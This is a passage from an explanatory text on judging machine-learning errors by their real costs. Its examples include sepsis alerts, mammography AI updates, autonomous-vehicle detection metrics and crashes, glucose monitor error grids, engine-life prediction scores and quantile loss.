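Suppose a clinic installed the update and kept MASAI's rule of two readers for a score of 10. It would send 642 more of these examinations to a second reader, an increase of about 5 per cent, and second readers would see 47 more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. This looks like a good exchange, although some scores moved in the wrong direction. The score rose to 10 for 58 of the cancers found at screening but fell below 10 for 11 others, including 3 that both radiologists had originally considered suspicious. Among interval cancers, the score rose to 10 for 23 and fell below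 10 for 24.

The effect also depends on the threshold. If the clinic had let scores of 1 to 7 pass without a human reading, version 1.7 would have missed 32 of the 737 cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 would have missed 10. Interval cancers in that range rose from 61 to 67.

An update can therefore change both error rates while the threshold stays the same, so evidence from a trial of one version may not apply to the next. Before switching, a clinic can run the new version on stored examinations with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did, and then choose the threshold again. That check is incomplete because the Norwegian radiologists worked without AI, and their records cannot show how many women they would have recalled after seeing the new scores. All the images also came from one manufacturer's machines.

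### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, also seems to call for a low threshold, because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays for their paper *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. About 12 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

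No threshold could have fixed this. A lower one would have caught more patients with sepsis, but it would also have added alerts when nearly one in five patients already had one. Part of the problem was the training labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to flag patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised.

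In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), and found that the second did better on every measure. They then looked for the cutoff score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each system.

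| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Specificity | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. When sepsis is rarer, a smaller share of alarms are true. MetroHealth has the highest specificity in the table, but a smaller share of its alarms are true than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

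The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable in those cases. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk, so a hospital cannot put a threshold from the cost formula straight into the software. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4 per cent of cases and 11.4 per cent of its alarms were true. These figures use one clinical definition of sepsis, which 5,832 of the 198,494 visits met. Only 2,366 met a definition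 based on US hospital quality reporting, so the same alarm can be true under one definition and false under the other.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one prediction. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from a hospital group around Boston. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospital stay once, by its highest score, and 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. The researchers used the general version of the model without local retraining, which may have made the results worse.

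None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. There is some encouraging evidence that a different sepsis alert, TREWS, does. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a five-hospital study in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But response times were not randomised, and the clinicians who responded promptly may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than MASAI's.

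### How false alarms turn into misses

False alarms can do harm beyond wasting the time of whoever checks them. Staff who hear too many alarms may respond late, stop believing them or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, found no agreed definition of the term, but many of the publications it covers mention these responses. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 device alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier studies in which more than 80 per cent of alarms needed no clinical action.

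Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and staff respond in time to 90 per cent of its alarms, so 72 patients get prompt help. The hospital then lowers the alarm threshold, and the model raises an alarm for 90 of the 100. If the extra false alarms reduce timely responses to 70 per cent, only 63 patients get prompt help, even though the model's sensitivity has increased.

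By default, the cost formula counts each false alarm separately, but in a busy ward each one may also reduce staff attention and make the next miss more likely. C_FP should include this effect, and including it raises the best threshold.

The evidence that alarm fatigue makes staff less responsive is stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that 93 per cent of nurses in one study said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites a US observational study in which nurses exposed to more needless alarms took longer to respond, but its own survey found only weak correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons for missed care. Of the 48 studies of alerting covered by the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*,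 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Much of this research concerns bedside monitors and wearable sensors, so a hospital that installs a sepsis classifier would have to measure its own staff's response rate. It should also watch for the opposite problem, over-reliance, in which staff stop looking for patients the model has not flagged.

Muting repeated alerts reduces their number but can cause new misses. When Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the number of alerts dropped substantially, but the share of true ones stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues tested the same interval and found that muting reduced the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53. This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Tuttle's team suggests that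 patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then silences the later, correct one. The hospital would then miss the patient even if nurses answered all the alerts they received.

### More than two classes

A road-sign classifier chooses among dozens of labels, and the harm from confusing two of them depends on which two. Reading a 50 speed-limit sign as 60 is usually a small error. Reading a stop sign as a priority-road sign, which tells the driver that other traffic must give way, could send the car into a junction at full speed, while the reverse error makes it stop unnecessarily.

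The usual rule is to pick the likeliest label. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* shows that this is the best choice only if every confusion costs the same. Otherwise, the system should calculate an expected cost for each possible choice j and take the lowest:

expected cost of j = the sum over all classes k of p(k) × C(j, k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the true class is k, and C(j, k) is the cost of choosing class j when the true class is k. Suppose a classifier assigns a dirty sign probabilities of 0.10 for "stop", 0.05 for "give way" and 0.85 for "priority road". The costs in the table are illustrative.

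| Choice | If truly "stop" | If truly "give way" | If truly "priority road" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.30 |
| "Give way" | 20 | 0 | 3 | 4.55 |
| "Priority road" | 100 | 60 | 0 | 13.00 |

The car should act on "stop", although that label has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. If heavy traffic behind the car raised the penalty for a needless stop from 5 to 10, the expected penalty for "stop" would rise to 8.55 and "give way" would be the best choice. As before, the probabilities must be calibrated, which is harder to ensure when somebody has deliberately altered the sign.

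The system's choices don't have to correspond one-to-one with the model's labels. If the car could slow down and take more pictures, with a loss of 2 whatever the sign turned out to be, that would be better than the choices in all three rows.

Filling in such a table for every pair of signs would be laborious, since 40 classes have 1,560 possible confusions. Engineers can reduce the work by grouping signs according to what the car must do, then estimating how harmful it would be to confuse one group with another. They should also report test errors by group, because overall accuracy doesn't show which signs the model confuses. An app that sorts holiday photographs by subject rarely needs any of this. It can pick the most likely label, because mistaking a beach for a lake is about as bad as the reverse.

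## Detection: missed, phantom and misplaced objects

A detector can make more kinds of error than a classifier because it must find and locate each object as well as label it. In a car, the planner relies on the detector's list of objects, and usually also on speeds that a tracker estimates from how their bounding boxes move. The table compares five errors in a car with the same errors in a low-stakes program that counts bottles on a shop shelf.

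| Error | Possible effect in a car | Possible effect in a shelf count |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The path runs through the space the object occupies | One bottle too few |
| Phantom | The car brakes or swerves for nothing | One bottle too many |
| Wrong position or size | The car brakes too late, too early or passes too close | None, if the box still covers the bottle |
| Wrong class | The planner expects the wrong movement, such as a pedestrian staying in a traffic lane | The shop reorders the wrong drink |
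| Lost track | The car forgets where an object was and how it was moving | None in a single photograph |

When a program counts bottles on a shelf, missed and phantom objects can cancel out. If it misses 5 of 100 bottles and reports 5 that don't exist, the count is still right. In a car, the location of each pedestrian matters, so a phantom pedestrian on the left doesn't make up for a missed one on the right.

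### Average precision

The standard score for detectors is average precision (AP). To calculate it for one class, evaluators sort the detector's boxes by score, from highest to lowest, and check whether each one matches a real object. They then go down the list, working out precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the version that Waymo uses for its public dataset:

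AP = the sum over i of (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) × p(rᵢ₊₁)

Here the r values are the successive levels of recall, and p(r) is the highest precision at a recall of r or more. Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes.

| Score of box | Matches a real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
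| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by 0.25 three times, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75. AP is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

Average precision (AP) does not account for where a missed object is. In the example of a detector that never finds the fourth car, AP is 0.69 whether that car is parked 50 metres away in the next lane or stands 10 metres ahead in the vehicle's path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares these two cases and points out that a planner would have to respond to them very differently. Mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP across classes, also ignores how dangerous a miss is. If a test set has as many pedestrians as cars, missing a child in the lane lowers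 mAP about as much as missing a distant parked car. If cars are ten times as common, each pedestrian counts about ten times as much as each car, but only because there are fewer pedestrians.

AP also covers all confidence thresholds, although the car will use only one. A detector can raise its AP by adding correct boxes that the car would discard because their scores are below its threshold.

For the shelf counter, equal weights are reasonable, because one bottle is worth about as much as another.

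### An obstacle placed too far away

AP can also give the same result for distance errors in opposite directions. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards an obstacle 40 metres away, and the detector places the obstacle at 45 metres. To stop evenly in 45 metres, the planner chooses a deceleration of

20² / (2 × 45) = 4.44 metres per second squared

When the car has covered 40 metres, its speed is still

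√(20² − 2 × 4.44 × 40) = 6.7 metres per second

so it hits the obstacle at about 24 kilometres per hour. If the detector places the obstacle at 35 metres instead, the car brakes at 5.7 metres per second squared and stops 5 metres short. This may surprise a driver behind, but the car doesn't hit the obstacle.

With even braking, the impact speed is v × √(e / (d + e)), where v is the initial speed, d the true distance and e the amount by which the detector overestimates it. Because of the square root, small errors have a disproportionately large effect. Placing an obstacle only 1 metre too far away would lead to an impact at 3.1 metres per second.

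Repeated measurement can correct the error. If the detector returns the right distance one second later, the car is 22 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 15.6 metres per second. Braking at about 5.4 metres per second squared will then stop it in time. Even a detector that always overestimates the distance by 12.5 per cent would in principle let the car stop, because the error shrinks as the car approaches and the planner keeps increasing the braking. A constant error of 5 metres does not shrink, so the car still hits the obstacle at 6.7 metres per second, however often the detector measures, unless engineers add a margin around the box.

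Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, found the same asymmetry in simulated driving. They gave a planner the true positions of surrounding objects, shifted some of them by 0.6 metres and recorded a driving score that accounts for collision risk. They also calculated their own measure, planning-aware AP, which counts an object as missed if its nearest surface is placed more than 0.5 metres too far away.

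| Objects shifted | Direction | mAP | Planning-aware AP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 metres | Closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 metres | Farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 metres | Closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 metres | Farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

Moving nearby objects closer slightly improved the driving score and moving them farther away clearly lowered it, but mAP was almost the same in both cases. Planning-aware AP differs between the two directions, but it also falls to 25 when only distant objects are moved farther away, a change that hardly affected the driving. It therefore reflects the direction of an error better than its urgency.

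Other errors lowered the driving score but left mAP at 100. Turning the objects by 7.5 degrees lowered the score to 0.854, and delaying the detections by half a second lowered it to 0.898.

Delay can also change which detector is best. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had an mAP of 68.4, against 64.3 for the lidar-only TransFusion-L. But BEVFusion took 119 milliseconds per scene and TransFusion-L took 80. When Tanaka and colleagues accounted for how far objects move in that time, BEVFusion scored 49.2 and TransFusion-L 53.6. With faster software on the same graphics card, BEVFusion was ahead again. A team should therefore compare detectors on the hardware that will be in the car.

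### Weighting the side that faces the car

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a measure that treats underestimated and overestimated distances differently. Their Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) set two conditions for a predicted box:

- Seen from the car, it must cover the whole of the real object.
- Seen from above, its side facing the car must be no farther away than the object's.

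The USC score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers by a distance ratio, which is the true distance divided by the predicted one. The ratio is averaged over three points on the object's near side and cannot exceed 1. In the braking example, a box of the right size placed at 45 metres instead of 40 would look 40/45 as wide and as tall as the obstacle, so it would cover about 79 per cent of the obstacle. The distance ratio would be 0.89, giving a score of about 0.70. The same box placed at 35 metres would score 1.

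USC applies only to boxes that match a real object, so it leaves out missed and phantom objects. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, orientation, speed and other properties. In earlier simulations, the group compared each measure with how often the simulated car crashed.

| Measure | Correlation with collision rate, ignoring its sign |
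|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC alone | 0.814 |
| NDS and USC combined (NDS-USC) | 0.925 |

Going by the squared correlations, mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and NDS-USC for about 86 per cent. USC alone is hardly better than NDS alone, so the improvement comes from combining them. This is good evidence for using NDS-USC to choose between detectors, though the group that designed the metric also ran the test. The correlation can't be used to determine what score would be safe enough.

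USC requires accurate three-dimensional boxes for the real objects, but no planner or map. It does not account for whether an object is in the car's path, and it gives too high a score to predicted boxes that are much too large or too near. A predicted box twice the size of the car ahead and 10 metres too close could get a full score and still make the vehicle brake for no reason.

A second measure from the group, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), reduces this problem. It works like ordinary IoU, except that each part of the real object has a weight of

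(distance to the object's centre / distance to that part)^α

When α is 2, a car whose centre is 10 metres ahead has a weight of 1.56 at its rear bumper, 8 metres ahead, and 0.69 at its front bumper, 12 metres ahead. A box that leaves out the rear bumper therefore scores lower than one that leaves out the front bumper. An oversized box also loses marks.

Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the training loss of SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path. With α set to 4, the average collision rate over ten training runs fell by nearly 30 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. NDS, the standard score, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team that chose models by NDS would have rejected the one with fewer collisions. The test used recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. Other road users in a recording cannot react to the planned path, so the reduction on a real road could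 be larger or smaller.

Using EC-IoU, Liao and colleagues also found a weakness in a system that combines a car's own lidar with roadside lidar. For objects visible from the car, adding the roadside sensors raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU, mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

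### Measuring what the car would have to do

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's list, and compare the two paths. Kaul and colleagues cite PKL, a measure of this kind. It takes the whole scene into account, so missing a parked car in a side street doesn't affect the score if the path stays the same. However, it requires a working planner, and the result depends on which one evaluators choose. If the planner keeps well away from everything, the comparison may not reveal errors that would cause a crash with a less cautious one. A large change in the path is also ambiguous, because it could mean stopping for a phantom or failing to stop for a child.

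Kaul and colleagues instead calculate the effort that each error would require, without a planner. For a phantom, the braking needed at any moment is

a = (v − u)² / (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

where v is the car's speed, u the phantom's apparent speed, R the distance between them and t the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. They multiply the average braking by how long the phantom lasts to get a total loss of speed. For a missed object, they record the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any point during the miss.

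In one nuScenes recording, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking needed at any moment was mild, at most 1.6 metres per second squared, but over the 19 seconds it added up to 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. In a recording from another dataset, Argoverse 2, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The hardest braking required was 2.4 metres per second squared, only "moderate" on the researchers' scale.

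That rating understates how serious the miss was, because it assumes that the car would start braking at that moment. A car that depended on this detector would have gone 16 seconds without a reason to brake. The speed-loss totals for phantoms can also be misleading. The highest total for a single phantom was 200 metres per second (720 kilometres per hour), because the recorded car never slowed down for the phantom and the calculation kept adding braking. The totals are better for ranking phantoms than for predicting what a car would do.

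Ranking systems by the total braking their phantom objects require can give a different order from ranking them by the number of phantoms. On nuScenes, a system called AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms required about 50 per cent more braking in total, partly because they lasted longer. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT's braking total was less than half of CenterPoint's, so the ranking does not necessarily carry over between datasets.

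The calculation needs the true positions and speeds of all objects, so engineers can use it only on recordings. It also has no information about lanes. On nuScenes, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that it marked as critical were outside the vehicle's path, many of them more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the calculation for finding recordings worth a closer look, not for certifying that a car is safe.

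EPSM, the measure that Gamerdinger and colleagues propose, does include lanes. It rates each missed object by how soon it could collide with the car and how badly the collision could injure someone, using statistical models of real accidents. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. A separate score rates how accurately the system detects its own lane. EPSM then combines the two:

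S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

The fifth power prevents a good score on one task from offsetting a bad score on the other. With perfect object detection and a lane score of 0.4, the combined score is 0.48, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.70. A final adjustment depends on where the missed objects are. Missing a car in the next lane matters less if the vehicle has correctly located the edge of its own lane, and more if it has placed its lane over the space the car occupies.

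In one test scenario, the detector missed a car that was approaching a junction from the left and was on course for a collision. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other objects, but EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames.

The example shows that the formula responds to danger, but Gamerdinger and colleagues tested it with artificial sensor models, not real detectors. Evaluators also need a detailed map and the true speeds of all road users. The severity rating describes a collision with a missed object, so it does not measure the harm from braking for a phantom.

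### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in that time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
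| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

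The software detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, it could have stopped in about 29 metres, or about 42 if the braking built up as gradually as the software required. A consistent wrong label might have done less harm than a changing one, because the software would have kept a record of her movement across the road, though it might still have expected her to turn and follow the lane.

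Average precision (AP) would count the wrong labels as errors, but it scores each frame separately, so it cannot show that a label change erased the object's history. Engineers who test a detector for this purpose should also measure how often each object's label changes and check whether its track continues after the change. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

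The software also delayed emergency braking by one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and by the end of the delay it could no longer prevent the collision. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

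The detector's errors were only part of the cause. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

### Hard braking without a phantom

Needless braking can also injure people. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating sudden braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. According to the recall notice, *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025), the vehicles could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

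The cyclists and motorcyclists in the notice were real, although people often call this behaviour phantom braking. The software may have misjudged where they were going, or responded badly to a correct prediction. Counting phantom boxes would not reveal either fault. To find them, engineers have to check whether each instance of hard braking was necessary. NHTSA did something close to this when it requested Zoox's records of such events.

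### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recall notices usually describe what a car did, not which component failed, so only some of the recent ones clearly concern detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed by Zoox, describes a tracking failure. In rare cases, a vehicle that had stopped or was barely moving could drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Few test sets are likely to contain this situation.

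NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes. Smoke has no clear edges, so a detector that outputs bounding boxes may not be suited to it.

In other cases, the error came after detection, so more accurate bounding boxes alone would probably not have fixed it. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in May 2026 because they could slow down for standing water on faster roads but then drive into it. The cars could fail to stop even after detecting the water, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A year earlier, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles that could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle approaching slowly from the side, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025).

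It is sometimes unclear whether a collision began with a missed detection or a planning error. Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles that could hit gates and chains followed at least 16 low-speed collisions, according to Government Technology's *After Minor Barrier Crashes, Waymo Recalled 1,200 Robotaxis* (2025). Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, reports no injuries and gives no cause. A detector can easily miss a thin chain, but a planner that treated a detected gate as passable would cause the same collision. The cause is also unclear in the June 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which robotaxis drove into closed motorway construction zones. The vehicles may have missed the signs and cones, or detected them without treating the road as closed.

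The notices also don't show how common each error is, because they count the vehicles running the faulty software, not how often it failed. They are more useful as a source of test scenarios, including tests of fixes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that could pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). To test such a fix, engineers need to check whether the car stops and stays stopped, as well as whether the detector finds the bus.

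## Regression: the size, direction and place of an error

A model that returns a number is almost never exactly right, so engineers have to decide which errors matter. They usually summarise errors with the mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the truth, or the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large mistakes. Like the squared loss used in training, both ignore the direction of an error and where on the scale it occurs. Minimising the average error during training can also lead a model to predict a value that would be dangerous to act on.

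### The same error at different glucose levels

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, which measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and uses an algorithm to estimate the level in the blood. Suppose the monitor reads 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) too high. If the true level is 60, which is dangerously low, the monitor shows 90, so the wearer sees a normal reading and has no reason to eat sugar. If the true level is 200, the monitor shows 230, and the same error would change the treatment little because both levels are high.

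Percentages help, since the first error is 50 per cent and the second only 15. But reading 100 as 150 is also a 50 per cent error, and it matters much less because both values are within the usual target range of 70 to 180.

Clarke and colleagues introduced an error grid in 1987 to deal with this. Evaluators plot each reading against a reference blood test, and the zone the point falls in shows how the error could affect treatment. The zone definitions below follow *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, a review of glucose sensors, and each includes an example error.

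| Zone | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the true value | 200 read as 230 |
| B | More than 20% off, but would not lead to wrong treatment | 100 read as 150 |
| C | Would lead to unnecessary treatment | 150 read as 280 |
| D | Hides a dangerous high or low | 60 read as 90 |
| E | Shows a low as a high, or a high as a low | 60 read as 200 |

Experts set the borders between zones by clinical judgement and have redrawn them several times. For the latest version, the Diabetes Technology Society convened 89 specialists, who smoothed the borders of an earlier grid and defined five zones for both continuous monitors and ordinary blood glucose meters (*The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, 2024). In data from 18 meters, only 2.6 per cent of readings moved between zones A and B. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection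 and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* notes that nobody has developed a grid specifically for newborn babies, so existing grids may not reflect the accuracy that babies need.

The society also rates errors in the trend, or how fast glucose is rising or falling. According to Healio (2025), it rates substantially underestimating a rise as a high risk and substantially overestimating one as an extreme risk. Torimoto and Okada (2026) explain in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* that an exaggerated rise can prompt someone to take insulin they don't need. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low.

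A high average error doesn't always mean that readings are dangerous. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, the average relative error was 15.3 per cent, but more than 98 per cent of readings at each stage of the study fell into the low-to-moderate risk zones of the society's grid. Moderate-risk errors can still matter to a patient under anaesthetic, who cannot report feeling unwell.

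A good average can also hide poor results at low glucose levels. *MetaboNet-Bench*, a test of models that forecast glucose in type 1 diabetes, found that a model called GluForecast did best overall 30 minutes ahead, both on conventional measures and on the society's grid. But at the lowest glucose levels, extending a straight line from recent readings gave the smallest errors up to 30 minutes ahead. Low readings are rare because patients try to avoid them, so they have little effect on an overall score.

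Reporting accuracy separately for each glucose range exposes this weakness. Torimoto and Okada list criteria that the US Food and Drug Administration applies to monitors that patients can use without a confirming finger-prick test. Below 70 mg/dL, at least 85 per cent of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the true level. From 70 to 180 mg/dL, at least 70 per cent must be within 15 per cent of it, and above 180 mg/dL, at least 80 per cent must be. A reading that is 30 mg/dL too high is therefore outside the permitted margin when the true level is 60 mg/dL, but just inside it when the true level is 200 mg/dL.

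### Predicting engine failure too early or too late

The direction of an error matters especially when a model predicts how long a machine will last. An airline that replaces an engine 20 flights too early wastes some of the engine's useful life, but if it waits 20 flights too long, the engine may fail in the air. The same kind of model can estimate how many pages an office printer's cartridge has left, but a late warning there only means somebody has to fetch a new one.

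Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, simulated engines that each began with a random amount of wear and then lost flow and efficiency at an exponential rate. More than seventy publications have used data from the same simulator, according to *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods*, which also gives the results of the winning entries in a 2008 contest on prognostics and health management (PHM), the prediction of machine failures. The score commonly used for that contest depends on d, the predicted remaining life minus the true one, measured in operating cycles:

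score = exp(−d/13) − 1, if the prediction is too early (d is below 0)

score = exp(d/10) − 1, otherwise

A lower score is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Size of error | Score if early | Score if late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 cycles | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 40 cycles | 20.7 | 53.6 |
| 60 cycles | 100.0 | 402.4 |

A late prediction always receives a larger penalty than an equally early one, and the gap widens as the error grows. The total score is the sum of the penalties for all engines, and a single prediction 60 cycles late adds more to it than 60 predictions each 20 cycles late. This emphasizes the worst errors, but it also means that one unusual engine can determine which of two models ranks higher.

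The formula does not account for how much life the engine has left. Overestimating by 20 cycles scores 6.4 whether the engine has 150 cycles left or 15. With 150 left, the airline has plenty of time to correct the estimate at later inspections, but with 15 left, the next inspection may come too late. The penalty for overestimating is also mild. At 20 cycles, it is less than twice the penalty for underestimating, though an airline would probably consider an engine failure many times worse than an unnecessary replacement.

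### The best forecast when costs are unequal

If engineers can estimate the cost of an error in each direction, they can calculate which number the model should return. Let C_under be the cost of each unit by which the forecast is too low, and C_over the cost of each unit by which it is too high. Let F be the probability that the true value is below the forecast. Raising the forecast slightly saves C_under per unit if the true value is higher, which has probability 1 − F, and costs C_over per unit if it is lower. It is therefore worth raising the forecast as long as

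(1 − F) × C_under > F × C_over

The best forecast is the point at which the two sides are equal:

F = C_under / (C_under + C_over)

The result is a quantile, a value that the true value falls below with a given probability, F. The reasoning is the same as for the cost-based threshold in classification. If underestimating is nine times as harmful as overestimating, F is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the model should return the 90th percentile.

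For example, a hospital forecasts how much blood it will need for surgery tomorrow. Any amount from 0 to 20 units is equally likely. Each unit it is short counts as 9 points of harm, and each unit it prepares and throws away counts as 1. Forecasting the mean, 10 units, gives an expected harm of 25 points. Forecasting the 90th percentile, 18 units, gives an expected harm of 9 points, although the average error is larger.

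For engine life, by contrast, overestimating does more harm than underestimating. If each cycle of overestimate does nine times as much harm as each cycle of underestimate, and the engine is equally likely to last any number of cycles from 100 to 200, the best forecast is the 10th percentile, or 110 cycles.

Engineers can train a model to predict a quantile by changing its loss. For each example, the loss is the size of the error multiplied by C_under if the prediction is too low, or by C_over if it is too high. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that training on such a quantile loss estimates the chosen quantile, just as training on squared error estimates the mean.

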